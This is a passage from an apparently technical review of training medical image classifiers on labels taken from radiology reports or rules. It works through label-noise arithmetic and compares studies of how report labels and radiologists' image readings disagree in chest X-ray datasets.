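The scan model has one shared network and a separate attention mechanism for each of the 26 regions that were most often abnormal. Nobody gave it the position of the liver, but it could learn where to look because, over thousands of exams, the liver label tends to vary with what the scan shows in the liver. Attention improved the mean AUROC by 3 points over summing all positions. The model's AUROC was above 0.75 in 22 of the 26 regions, including 0.92 for the liver.

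Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained the model on about 400 exams that radiologists had labeled in 16 hours. This version scored an average of 22 points lower than the one trained on 6,530 weakly labeled exams, and it did no better than chance in nine regions. The size of the gap isn't surprising, because 400 exams are very few for a network that has to find small spots in a whole body.

The region labels also helped with rare findings such as an abnormal pancreas, which appeared in only 201 training exams. A model that first learned the 26 regions reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the pancreas, while one that first learned only whether anything in the body was abnormal reached 0.62.

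For all these scores, radiologists made the test labels by reading the reports, and they counted any region a report didn't mention as normal. In one case, the model flagged mild uptake in a small groin lymph node. The reporting radiologist had judged it probably harmless and left it out of the report, so the model's answer counted as an error.

A current language model could probably assign findings to regions from written instructions, without the 1,279 labeled sentences. It could also read the whole report before giving one answer per region, which would avoid counting repeated mentions twice. Regions the radiologist didn't mention would still be a problem.

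### Rules that read the image

Some archives have no useful text. *Weakly supervised classification of aortic valve malformations using unlabeled cardiac MRI sequences* (Fries, Varma and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for heart valves with two flaps instead of the usual three in a large British research collection of unlabeled scans. The five rules used measurements from a simple program that outlined the blood flowing through the valve and calculated the outlined region's area, perimeter, brightness and two measures of shape. Flow through a normal valve looks round, while flow through a two-flap valve looks more like an ellipse or a lopsided triangle.

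The rules labeled six frames around the moment of strongest flow, and a label model combined those labels into a probability for each frame. A patient counted as positive only if the six probabilities averaged above 0.9. If any frame fell below 0.5, the patient got that frame's low probability, and the team dropped the 7 percent of patients who met neither condition. This is almost the opposite of multiple-instance learning, and it makes sense here because a valve has the same number of flaps in every frame.

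A model trained on the resulting 4,239 weak labels reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the same design trained on 106 hand-labeled patients. But the test set had only three patients with the malformation. Over five training runs, the weakly supervised model made nine of 15 possible detections (60 percent recall), and the model trained on hand labels made eight.

In a larger check on 9,230 other patients, those the model classified as having the malformation were 1.8 times as likely to have a serious heart problem over time. This doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because other valve diseases could also explain the higher risk. When a cardiologist reviewed 100 of the model's positive cases, only 28 had a two-flap valve, and another 47 had a different valve disease.

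Unlike a model trained on labels from reports, this one had access to everything the rules used, so it could learn to reproduce their mistakes, much as a text model could relearn the "pneumo" rule. The cardiologist found turbulent flow in 34 of the 100 positive cases. Turbulence makes the outline irregular even when the valve is normal, so it could well have caused errors in both the rules' labels and the model's predictions.

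## Why a model can learn from labels computed on an input it never sees

An image model trained on report labels can't copy the labeling rules the way the heart valve model could, because it doesn't receive the report text. It has to fit labels that are sometimes wrong for reasons the image doesn't show. A short calculation shows what the model learns from these labels and when that is useful.

### From true labels to weak labels

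Let $Y$ be 1 if a finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The weak label $\tilde{y}$ has sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$. (Here $f$ is a rate, not the target model.) $Y$ can be the image label or the patient's actual condition, as long as $s$ and $f$ are measured against the same one.

Because cross-entropy pushes the output toward the average label, a flexible enough network with enough data gives an image $x$ the output $P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x)$. This always splits into two parts:

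$$P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x) = P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid Y=1, x)\,P(Y=1 \mid x) + P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid Y=0, x)\,P(Y=0 \mid x)$$

Now assume that the label's errors are independent of the image once the true label is known. The two conditional probabilities are then $s$ and $f$ for every image, and

$$P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x) = f + (s-f)\,P(Y=1 \mid x)$$

Suppose that $s$ is 0.7, $f$ is 0.05, and 600 of 1,000 films that look alike to the network have the finding. The rules label 420 of those 600 positive, and 20 of the other 400, so the average label is 0.44, which matches 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.6.

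| True probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.245 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.635 | 0.7 |

The relationship is a straight line with slope $s - f$. As long as $s$ is greater than $f$, a film with a higher true probability gets a higher output, so the network ranks the films just as it would if trained on perfect labels. The rule only has to give the label 1 more often to positive cases than to negative ones.

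The outputs, however, are not correct probabilities. A film that certainly shows the finding gets 0.7. An output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of (0.5 − 0.05)/0.65, or about 0.69, so a hospital using 0.5 as its cutoff would dismiss some films that are more likely than not to be positive. If $s$ were 0.4, no output could exceed 0.4, and the network would classify every film as negative at that cutoff while still ranking them perfectly.

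Anyone who knows $s$ and $f$ can undo this by subtracting $f$ from the output and dividing by $s - f$, or more simply by moving the cutoff to the midpoint of $s$ and $f$, here 0.375. But estimating the two rates requires a sample of images labeled by radiologists, because the label model estimates accuracy only against the report label.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that the 0.5 cutoff remains correct if both kinds of error are equally common. Report labels often don't meet that condition because omissions can be far more common than false positives, as in the head MRI labels.

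### Comparing models on weak labels

Wrong labels also affect test scores. Suppose 20 percent of films have the finding, with $s$ and $f$ as before. About 78 percent of the weak positives are then truly positive, as are 7 percent of the weak negatives. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes corrupted data as two mixtures of this kind. Working through the possible pairs of films gives the AUROC that a model gets on weak labels:

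$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{weak}} = 0.5 + (0.78 - 0.07)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

A model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score only 0.78 against weak labels. A better model would still score higher, so a team could use weak labels to choose between two models, even though both scores would be too low.

Accuracy is less reliable. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that if every label has the same chance of being flipped, the model that disagrees least with the noisy labels is expected to be the most accurate. This may not hold when the error rates differ. If $s$ is 0.4, $f$ is 0.05 and 20 percent of films are positive, a perfect model disagrees with 16 percent of the weak labels, while a model that calls every film negative disagrees with only 12 percent.

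### Why more noise needs more data

Noise brings the average labels of different films closer together. With perfect labels, films with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 have average labels 0.6 apart. With an $s$ of 0.7 and an $f$ of 0.05, the averages are 0.18 and 0.57, which are only 0.39 apart, while the random variation from film to film stays about the same.

Suppose 100 films look alike and half have the finding. With true labels, the estimated share of positives has a standard error of 0.05. With weak labels, the average label is 0.375 with a standard error of 0.048, and dividing by $s-f = 0.65$ to recover the true share raises the error to 0.074. Getting the error back to 0.05 would take about 220 films, or about 2,100 if $s$ were 0.4 and $f$ were 0.2. The number of films needed grows roughly as $1/(s-f)^2$, and if $s$ equals $f$, the true share can't be recovered from any number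 of films.

The same factor appears when researchers correct the training penalty instead of the output. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives a corrected penalty that equals, on average, the penalty a model would have got with true labels. For a weak positive with the rates above, it is

$$\tilde{\ell}(p, 1) = \frac{0.95\,\ell(p,1) - 0.30\,\ell(p,0)}{0.65} = 1.46\,\ell(p,1) - 0.46\,\ell(p,0)$$

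The correction removes the bias but gives every positive label, including the wrong ones, more influence. Only a larger sample can average out the added error.

More films also make it harder for a large network to memorize individual wrong labels.

### What separate inputs prevent

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that a model can copy a labeling rule completely when both use the same input. In its example, the rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. A model that counts words can fit these labels perfectly by giving those two words large weights and every other word a weight of zero. It then repeats all of the rule's mistakes and has no basis for judging reviews that contain neither word.

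The noise calculation doesn't apply here because the rule always gives the same review the same label, so identical reviews never have a mixture of right and wrong labels for the model to average over. Lang and colleagues found that a model corrected some of the rule's mistakes when it used a different representation of the text, in which it couldn't fit the rule exactly. A separate input makes it impossible for the model to copy the rule directly, but a different representation of the same input can also offer some protection against copying.

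One radiologist misspelled "cardiomegaly" as "cariomegaly", and the CheXpert labeler missed it. If a project counts a blank as a negative, that patient's film gets a label of 0 despite the enlarged heart. Nothing in the film indicates the typo, and most similar films have a correctly spelled report and a label of 1. The missed case therefore slightly lowers the network's output for all of these films, but doesn't teach it to call this kind of heart normal.

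On new films, the network can repeat a labeling error only if something in the image predicts it. Suppose one radiologist often writes "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", which the labeler misreads as reporting a fracture, and works only at a clinic with an unusual X-ray machine. The network could then learn to associate that machine's films with fractures, because the look of the films predicts the labeler's misreading of the text.

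### Co-training and conditional independence

The idea of using one description of a case to label another is older than its medical applications. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to find course home pages on university websites. One description of a page was the words on it, and the other was the words in the links that pointed to it. Writing the two descriptions as $x_a$ and $x_t$, their independence condition is

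$$P(x_a, x_t \mid Y) = P(x_a \mid Y)\,P(x_t \mid Y)$$

In other words, once you know whether a page is a course page, its text gives no further information about the wording of the links to it.

If this is true, any label computed from $x_a$ has errors that are independent of $x_t$ given $Y$, which is the assumption behind the straight line. Blum and Mitchell prove that a single weak rule on one description is then enough to learn an accurate classifier on the other from unlabeled pages alone, provided the problem is learnable with randomly flipped labels in the first place. The rule can be very weak. Suppose that a fifth of pages are course pages, that "handouts" appears on 5 percent of all pages, and that 60 percent of those are course pages. Then

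$$s = \frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.2} = 0.15, \qquad f = \frac{0.4 \times 0.05}{0.8} = 0.025$$

The rule misses 85 percent of course pages, so it falls outside earlier results, which required each error rate to be below one half. The proof requires only $s > f$. Learning from such a weak rule does take more data and computing time, and the paper's upper bound on running time grows with $1/(s-f)$, which is 8 here.

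Co-training passes labels in both directions between two classifiers. It starts from a few hand-labeled pages, trains one classifier on each description, and adds each classifier's most confident labels to a shared training set. In an experiment with 1,051 pages and only 12 initial labels, co-training cut the error of the page-text classifier from 12.9 to 6.2 percent, but that of the link-text classifier only from 12.4 to 11.6 percent. Labeling every page negative would have given an error of 22 percent. Cross-modal weak supervision passes labels in only one direction and starts from rules instead of hand labels.

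This argument also assumes less about the target input than Blum and Mitchell do. They assume that either description of a web page is enough to classify it correctly. An X-ray often leaves doubt about $Y$, and the straight line allows for that because $P(Y=1 \mid x)$ can take any value between 0 and 1.

The independence condition is harder to defend, as Blum and Mitchell acknowledge. They first suggest that it is fairly plausible because different people write the page and the links, but then say that their theorem makes it look less so. If the condition held exactly, the rule would only be needed to identify which class was which, because the pairings of pages and links would already divide the data into the two classes without any labels, which seldom happens in real collections.

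The condition is false for whole reports and films. It would mean that, among patients with a pleural effusion, a report of a huge effusion was as likely to accompany a film showing a small one as a film showing a large one. But the proof uses only the rule's label, not the full text. The rule labels both "large effusion" and "small effusion" as 1, which removes this particular dependence. The label's errors must also be independent of the film, and reducing the text to a label does not guarantee that.

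### Errors that depend on the image

The radiologist writes the report while looking at the film, so the report's errors probably depend on the film. For example, a faint finding is easier to overlook than an obvious one. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives blurry X-rays as an example of films that are more likely to be mislabeled. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes noise that varies with the input as a better model of real annotation errors than noise that depends only on the class.

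The equation still holds if each image has its own error rates:

$$P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x) = f(x) + \big(s(x)-f(x)\big)\,P(Y=1 \mid x)$$

Menon and colleagues derive this form, and *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) starts from a version for any number of classes. In that version, the points no longer have to lie on one line, so the order of the films may change.

Some kinds of dependence on the input preserve the order of cases. Suppose an obvious effusion has a true probability of 0.9 and a sensitivity $s$ of 0.9, a faint one has 0.5 for both, and the false-positive rate $f$ is 0.05 for each. The model's outputs are then 0.815 and 0.275, further apart than the true probabilities. The order is preserved whenever $s$ and $f$ stay constant or rise with the true probability, provided $s$ stays above $f$. Menon and colleagues prove that it is also preserved for a broad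 class of noise that is worst on borderline cases.

Blur can be worse, because it can change how films rank. Suppose labels are wrong 40 percent of the time for blurry films and 10 percent of the time for clear ones, whatever the true label. A blurry film with a true probability of 0.9 is then labeled positive with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and a clear film with a true probability of 0.7 is labeled positive with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. Both are still on the correct side of 0.5, because the two kinds of error are equally common within each group, but the clear film now ranks higher even though it is less likely to be positive.

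Enlarged hearts in intensive care, which reports often omit, are a more realistic case. Suppose reports mention an enlarged heart in 90 percent of the outpatients who have one but in only 30 percent of the intensive care patients who do, with a false-positive rate of 0.05 in both groups. The film itself usually shows which group a patient belongs to, through tubes, monitoring wires or the patient's position. Now take one film from each group:

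| | True probability | Sensitivity | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care film | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.275 |
| Outpatient film | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.305 |

The network reverses the order, ranking a patient who probably has a normal heart above one who almost certainly has an enlarged heart. No intensive care film can get an output above 0.3, so every outpatient film with a true probability of 0.3 or more ranks above all of them.

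More data wouldn't fix this, because it would only bring the two outputs closer to 0.275 and 0.305. A test set labeled from the reports wouldn't expose the problem either, because the network correctly predicts what the reports mention.

Within each group the ranking is still right, so a hospital could rank intensive care films and outpatient films separately. It could also correct each group with its own rates. Then (0.275 − 0.05)/0.25 gives back 0.9, and (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 gives back 0.3. Both remedies depend on knowing which groups matter, and there could be many that nobody thinks to check. The second also needs radiologists' labels for images from each group. About 30 positive images per group would be plenty to tell a sensitivity of 0.9 from one of 0.3, but telling 0.9 from 0.8 would take about 200.

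### What the data-programming guarantee assumes

Dunnmon and colleagues cite a stronger result to support their method. They write that under "certain basic statistical assumptions", the image model's test error has an upper bound that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of unlabeled cases, so four times as many cases would halve the bound. This is the usual rate for hand-labeled data.

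The theorem comes from Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*. Strictly, it limits how much worse the trained model is than the best model of the same design, so the error itself doesn't have to approach zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat{w}) - \ell(w^*)\right] \le \gamma + 4k\,\lVert \hat{\mu} - \mu^* \rVert$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the trained model, $w^*$ is the best possible one, and $k$ is the number of possible labels. $\gamma$ allows for imperfect training of the image model. The last factor, the distance between the label model's estimated and true parameters, shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ when the rules stay the same.

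The theorem is useful for estimating the rate of improvement but not its size. A simplified form of an earlier version, in *Data Programming* by Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), assumes at least 2,000 rules, each 80 to 90 percent accurate. It requires more than 300,000 unlabeled cases when its error parameter is set to 0.1. The 2018 theorem covers small numbers of rules, but its constants are still very large. For the head CT task, with seven rules and 4,000 scans, it gives a bound far above 1, even though it assumes the loss never exceeds 1.

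Both versions assume that the label model is correct, meaning that for some values of its parameters it exactly describes the joint distribution of the rules' votes and the true labels. This assumption fails if some rules are near-copies of each other, or if the rules are all less accurate on the same difficult reports and the model has no terms for that.

The other assumption is that once the votes $\lambda$ are known, the image gives no further information about the true label:

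$$P(Y \mid \lambda, x) = P(Y \mid \lambda)$$

The theorem's condition is about predicting the truth when the votes are known, and it is easy to confuse with the co-training condition, which is about predicting the votes when the truth is known. The theorem's condition makes the soft targets correct on average. If each case's target is $P(Y=1 \mid \lambda)$, then the targets of all the films that look like $x$ average exactly $P(Y=1 \mid x)$, and the model's outputs need no correction.

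Under the co-training condition, a model trained on soft targets needs a correction to recover the true probabilities. Suppose a single rule votes positive on 70 percent of films with a finding ($s = 0.7$) and 5 percent of films without it ($f = 0.05$), and the finding is present in 20 percent of films. The correct soft targets are 0.78 for a positive vote and 0.07 for a negative one. A film with a true probability of 0.9 gets a positive vote 63.5 percent of the time, so its average target is only 0.52. Films with higher true probabilities still get higher average targets, so the ranking is correct even though the probabilities are not. For a single weak label, the co-training condition is compatible with correct average targets only if the label is perfect or the image contains no information about the finding.

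Lang and colleagues object that if the theorem's condition held, training a classifier would bring no gain, because the rules' votes would already contain all the input's information about the label. This objection is serious when the rules and the model share an input. It is weaker for X-rays, since a model that works before anyone has written the report is useful even if it provides no information beyond what the report would contain. But the condition does rule out cases where the image could be used to correct the report.

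Whether real reports satisfy the condition depends on what $Y$ stands for. If $Y$ is the report label, the condition can be nearly true. The head CT rules covered every report and were already accurate, so the scan could add little about what the report said. The condition would hold less well for chest X-rays, where all the rules may abstain on a long description of a large effusion that is obvious in the film. If $Y$ is the image label, the condition fails whenever a report leaves out something visible, such as an enlarged heart.

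The guarantee is therefore mostly about learning to predict reports. Dunnmon and colleagues found that performance improved with more unlabeled cases, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm the theorem's assumptions, because the co-training condition also predicts improvement with more data. Even the network in the intensive care example could improve for a long time, until its main remaining errors were the reversed pairs of films.

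## Where report labels and radiologists' reading of the image disagree

The error rates in those examples were invented. Jain and colleagues measured real disagreement on the 500 studies of the CheXpert test set. The image labels were the majority vote of the five radiologists who saw only the images, and one radiologist labeled the reports' Impression sections without seeing the images.

The report labels include "uncertain" and the image labels don't, so Jain and colleagues calculated agreement twice, first counting every uncertain label as disagreeing with the image and then counting every one as agreeing. Over the eight categories with at least 50 positive images, kappa averaged between 0.31 and 0.43 and F1 between 0.47 and 0.56. The table leaves out one of the eight, "no finding". The disagreement counts in its last two columns match the higher F1 scores, so they apparently treat uncertain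 labels as agreeing.

| Finding | Kappa | F1 | Positive on image only | Positive in report only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 0.74 | 0.86 | 53 | 13 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 11 | 65 |
| Edema | 0.34 to 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 26 | 49 |
| Lung opacity | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.68 to 0.69 | 100 | 50 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.29 to 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | 101 | 15 |
| Atelectasis | −0.01 to 0.46 | 0.23 to 0.60 | 75 | 31 |
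| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 223 | 5 |

Reports and image readers agree little more than chance would predict on enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the middle of the chest). Agreement on atelectasis has the widest range because radiologists hedge about it so often. Reports omit many enlarged hearts that the image readers saw, but they mention many effusions that the image readers did not see.

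### Causes of the disagreements

A radiologist used the image, the full report and both sets of labels to review the disagreements. The paper explains selected cases but doesn't report how many disagreements each cause produced, so we have to estimate those numbers from the totals.

One cause of disagreement is a labeling convention. CheXpert's categories form a hierarchy, in which lung opacity is the parent of edema and enlarged cardiomediastinum is the parent of enlarged heart. The radiologist who labeled the reports was told to mark only the most specific finding, so a report of edema got a positive label for edema and a blank, which counts as negative, for lung opacity. The radiologists who read the images marked each category separately. If a film showed edema and the report mentioned it, the two labels for lung opacity would still disagree.

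By Jain and colleagues' counts, this convention can explain at most 65 of the 223 disagreements about the cardiomediastinum, though they suspect it produced them. It applies only when the report is positive for an enlarged heart, and at most 65 reports were (50 where the image readers agreed and 15 where they didn't). At least 158 disagreements must have another cause, probably that many radiologists didn't consider a slightly wide outline worth mentioning. For lung opacity, the convention could explain most of the 100 image-only cases, because the reports often mention edema and atelectasis.

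Labels and image readers most likely disagree about enlarged hearts because reports leave them out. In one intensive care case, the report's Impression mentions only a faint opacity at the base of the left lung that "could represent atelectasis versus consolidation", but the image readers also saw an enlarged heart. The reviewing radiologist explained that nobody had written it down because an enlarged heart isn't clinically relevant for this kind of film.

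Olatunji and colleagues found that reports omitted even more in their 1,000 studies. Image readers marked 121 enlarged hearts, and report readers found only 11 percent of them. Report readers also found 43 percent of the medical devices and foreign bodies that image readers marked, although 98 percent of the ones they did find were visible on the film. Two radiologists who reviewed selected cases attributed the overwhelming majority of disagreements to findings that needed no action, such as devices, unchanged findings and age-related wear in the spine. At Stanford, the reports mentioned about 80 percent of visible devices. Omission rates evidently vary a lot between collections, so a team can't use another hospital's figure.

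Some disagreements arise because the labels come from one section of the report and miss what the radiologist wrote in another, such as the enlarged heart mentioned only in the Findings. A project with access to the full reports could avoid these omissions.

Knowledge of earlier films, by contrast, can lead radiologists to report findings that image readers don't see. It explains the "decreased pulmonary edema" that image readers couldn't see, and probably many of the 65 effusions that appear only in the reports. Jain and colleagues often found phrases such as "trace residual" in the reports of those effusions.

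Radiologists also use different thresholds for marking a finding as present. One report's Impression notes that the patient was rotated and had not inhaled fully, and mentions a "possible small right pleural effusion". The report reader marked the effusion as present, and the image readers marked it as absent. On review it was borderline, so neither label is clearly wrong.

Finally, some reports contain outright errors. In one Impression, the radiologist "cannot exclude mild interstitial pulmonary edema" and finds no consolidation, but doesn't mention an effusion. The image readers saw one, and the reviewing radiologist decided that the report was wrong. Olatunji and colleagues describe outright errors as rare among both the reporting radiologists and the image readers.

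### How much comes from the study's design

A study with different rules could remove the disagreements caused by the hierarchy and by the missing Findings section. The two sets of labels could also differ because different people made them. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* by having the same two radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge and, separately, the reports on them. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images.

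The labels still differed widely. Across twelve findings, the report labels were negative for 469 of the 794 positive image labels (59 percent), and the image labels were negative for 245 of the 618 positive report labels (40 percent). Agreement between report and image labels, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes near misses less, was about 0.55 for pleural effusion and 0.22 for consolidation.

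Reading the Findings section helps only a little. Fytas and colleagues labeled the two sections separately in 735 studies from MIMIC-CXR. Kappa between the sections of the same report averaged just 0.31 over four findings. This is partly because the Findings usually describe what is visible and the Impression interprets it. The Findings agreed better with the image than the Impression did, but not by much:

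| Finding | Findings section and image | Impression and image |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Lung opacity | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Atelectasis | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Consolidation | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Radiologists also disagree with each other about images, so these low values don't all show that the report lost something. In the Cambridge study, the two image readers had a kappa of only 0.15 for atelectasis, compared with 0.67 for effusion. When they labeled reports, their kappas were between 0.80 and 0.94. The CheXpert image labels have the same weakness. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the majority vote marked atelectasis as present in 153 of the 500 studies, but all five readers agreed on only 32 of those, so a different panel would have changed some of the labels.

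For effusion, report labels agree with image labels (0.55) almost as well as image readers agree with each other (0.67). For atelectasis, the image labels are too unstable to tell how much information the reports lost. Reports most clearly lose information about enlarged hearts and devices. A pacemaker is easy to see on the film, but if the report doesn't mention it, no change to the labeling rules can recover it.

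The disagreement can also change which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a large set of image models by AUROC. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first against the report labels ranked ninth against the image labels. Some of this difference is chance, since many models had similar scores. But the change in ranking weakens the earlier argument that a team can use weak labels to choose between models, which depends on label errors being independent of the image.

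### Audits of the public labels

In the public datasets, a program read the reports, which adds a second source of error. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, inspected about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and from MURA, a collection of bone X-rays, for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). In ChestX-ray14, the precision of the positive labels was mostly 10 to 30 percent lower than the dataset's documentation stated. The documented figures measured how well the program read the reports, while Oakden-Rayner compared the labels with the images.

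Other audits also found many wrong labels, but the share depends on who checks them. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, a radiologist checked 200 images from each dataset twice and accepted 65 to 68 percent of the ChestX-ray14 labels and 77 to 81 percent of the CheXpert labels. Three physicians who weren't radiologists checked 100 images from each and accepted 65 to 84 percent for ChestX-ray14 and 61 to 77 percent for CheXpert. The radiologist accepted a larger share of labels from CheXpert than from ChestX-ray14, but two of the three physicians accepted a smaller share.

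Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, checked the reports to find where the errors had started. Two radiologists also compared the labels with 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images per dataset for each of six labels. One radiologist agreed with 52 percent of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59 percent, and both agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia, agreement ranged from 15 to 45 percent.

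At least one radiologist rejected the label for 70 of the CheXpert images. In 64 of those cases, the report supported the radiologist and not the label. The results for MIMIC-CXR were similar, although the paper gives a total of 71 cases and its counts add up to 74. The labeler marked pneumonia as present for one report that reads "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

This seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, who found large disagreements even when a radiologist read the reports. But the two studies looked for different errors. Most of the images that Rafferty and Rajan selected had a positive label for some disease, and a misread sentence easily produces a false positive. Their design would mostly miss findings that the report omits, because an omission leaves no positive label to check. Olatunji and colleagues found both problems for the heart. The CheXpert labeler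 marked 240 reports as positive, but report readers confirmed only 13 percent of those, and the reports had omitted most of the enlarged hearts on the films.

Agreement across the full datasets is probably higher than Rafferty and Rajan's figures. Their study took equal numbers for each label, which gives rare and difficult findings more weight than they have in practice. It also treated CheXpert's "lung lesion" label as lung cancer, so a radiologist who saw a harmless nodule could reject a label that was correct in its original meaning. Agreement for that category was 15 to 40 percent.

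Radiologists can correct such labels by looking at the images, but this is the manual work that weak supervision was meant to avoid. For Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, radiologists reviewed about 37,000 images, including many from ChestX-ray14. The project still used a text model to label more than 560,000 others.

### VisualCheXbert: predicting the image label from the report

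Jain and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement without having radiologists label more images. Their program, VisualCheXbert, reads a report and predicts what radiologists would record from the film. Training it directly would require image labels for hundreds of thousands of films, so they trained it on an image model's predictions instead.

They first trained an image model on CheXpert's films, using labels from the rule-based labeler. They then ran it on the films in MIMIC-CXR to get a probability for each of fourteen categories on every film. Next, they trained a BERT text model to predict those probabilities from the Impression of each film's report. Finally, for each finding, they fitted a logistic regression that combines the text model's fourteen outputs into one positive or negative label. They fitted these regressions to the radiologists' image labels for the CheXpert test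 set, leaving out one study at a time and predicting its label.

Measured against the image labels, VisualCheXbert had an average F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the rule-based labeler, a gain of 0.14 (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.17). It also scored between 0.12 and 0.21 higher than the radiologist who had labeled the reports. VisualCheXbert could do better than the radiologist because it predicted what the image showed, while the radiologist recorded what the report said.

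A report can provide evidence for such a guess even when it doesn't mention the finding. When Jain and colleagues fitted a similar regression to the radiologist's report labels, a positive label for edema roughly doubled the odds of an enlarged cardiomediastinum on the image. A positive label for fracture cut the odds of a support device to about a sixth, probably because patients with fractures often come from the emergency department, while patients with tubes often come from intensive care.

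Let $g(x_t)$ be the image model's output for a film. The text model sees only the report $x_a$, so the best it can learn is the average output for films with similar reports:

$$v(x_a) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\,g(x_t) \mid x_a\,\right]$$

Suppose 100 similar intensive care reports don't mention the heart, and 60 of the films show an enlarged heart. Rule-based labels that count blanks as negative are wrong for those 60. If the image model gives 0.8 to the films with an enlarged heart and 0.2 to the others, the text model learns their average, 0.56, for all 100 reports. With a cutoff of 0.5, it labels them all positive and makes 40 errors instead of 60. This corrects the labels on average, but the text model can't identify which patients have an enlarged heart.

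The image model's random errors also average out, but its systematic errors do not. An image model trained on reports that mention only 30 percent of enlarged hearts in intensive care and have a false-positive rate of 5 percent would give these films scores of at most 0.3. Its average score over the 100 films would be about 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, and the text model would again label them all negative. The logistic regression could still fix this, because it learns from radiologists' image labels how often such reports go with an enlarged heart.

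The paper's results fit this account. When Jain and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with a cutoff for each finding, chosen on 200 other studies with image labels, the average F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.61. When they applied a logistic regression to the rule-based labels, without an image model, F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.65. The image model therefore added only about 0.03 to the F1 they could get from the rule-based labels and a few hundred image labels.

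Nearly half of the total gain comes from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.73. Because 253 of the 500 films are positive for this finding, a program that labeled every film positive would already score 0.67. If the rule-based labeler did that for this one finding, VisualCheXbert's average advantage would shrink from 0.14 to about 0.08.

The remaining improvement is still useful for enlarged heart, lung opacity, atelectasis and "no finding", where F1 rose by 0.12 to 0.16. For edema and pleural effusion, F1 changed by no more than 0.01. Reports often describe these two findings by comparison with earlier films, and a program that reads only the Impression has little basis for deciding whether a "decreased" effusion is still visible.

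VisualCheXbert seems to correct for common omissions and labeling conventions, with much of the correction coming from radiologists' image labels. It is unclear how many of the image model's mistakes VisualCheXbert also learned, because the paper compares overall scores, not errors on individual films. Whether VisualCheXbert's labels train a better image model is a separate question.

### When the report may be closer to the truth

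All these comparisons treat the image label as correct, but the radiologist who wrote the report knew more about the patient. Fytas and colleagues argue that neither kind of label is better in general. The image label records only what someone can see on the film, while the report label records an interpretation made to guide care.

In the Cambridge study, labels from reports and labels from images agreed least on consolidation, although the report readers agreed almost perfectly with one another about it (kappa 0.94). Fytas and colleagues explain that a radiologist often needs the clinical history to tell whether a white area is consolidation, and that image readers without the history tend to choose the broader label "lung opacity". If the patient has a fever and a cough, the more specific label in the report may well be correct.

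According to Jain and colleagues, the history can also bias radiologists, since the way a request presents the patient can lead them to a different diagnosis. A radiologist who expects pneumonia, for example, may see it in an ambiguous shadow. High agreement between report readers doesn't rule this out, because they are all reading the same radiologist's conclusion.

The argument for the report also applies to only some of the disagreements. It is strongest where the report mentions a finding that the image readers didn't see. Excluding the "no finding" label, such cases make up 311 of the 931 disagreements (one third) that Jain and colleagues counted. In the other two thirds, the image readers saw something that the report label marks as absent. The reporting radiologist may sometimes have had a good reason to dismiss it, but a report that omits a visible pacemaker is no closer to the patient's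 condition than the image readers' labels are.

Neither study checked its labels against CT scans or later diagnoses, which could show whether the reports or the image readings were right. A smaller step is to give the image readers more of the information the reporting radiologist had. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) describes a re-reading of 332 CheXpert images in which radiologists also see clinical notes and rate each finding from "definitely absent" to "definitely present". If readers with the notes agree with the reports much more often than readers without them, missing clinical history probably explains much of the disagreement, although the notes could also bias the reporting radiologists and the new readers toward the same mistake.

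## Whether the image model becomes more accurate than its labels

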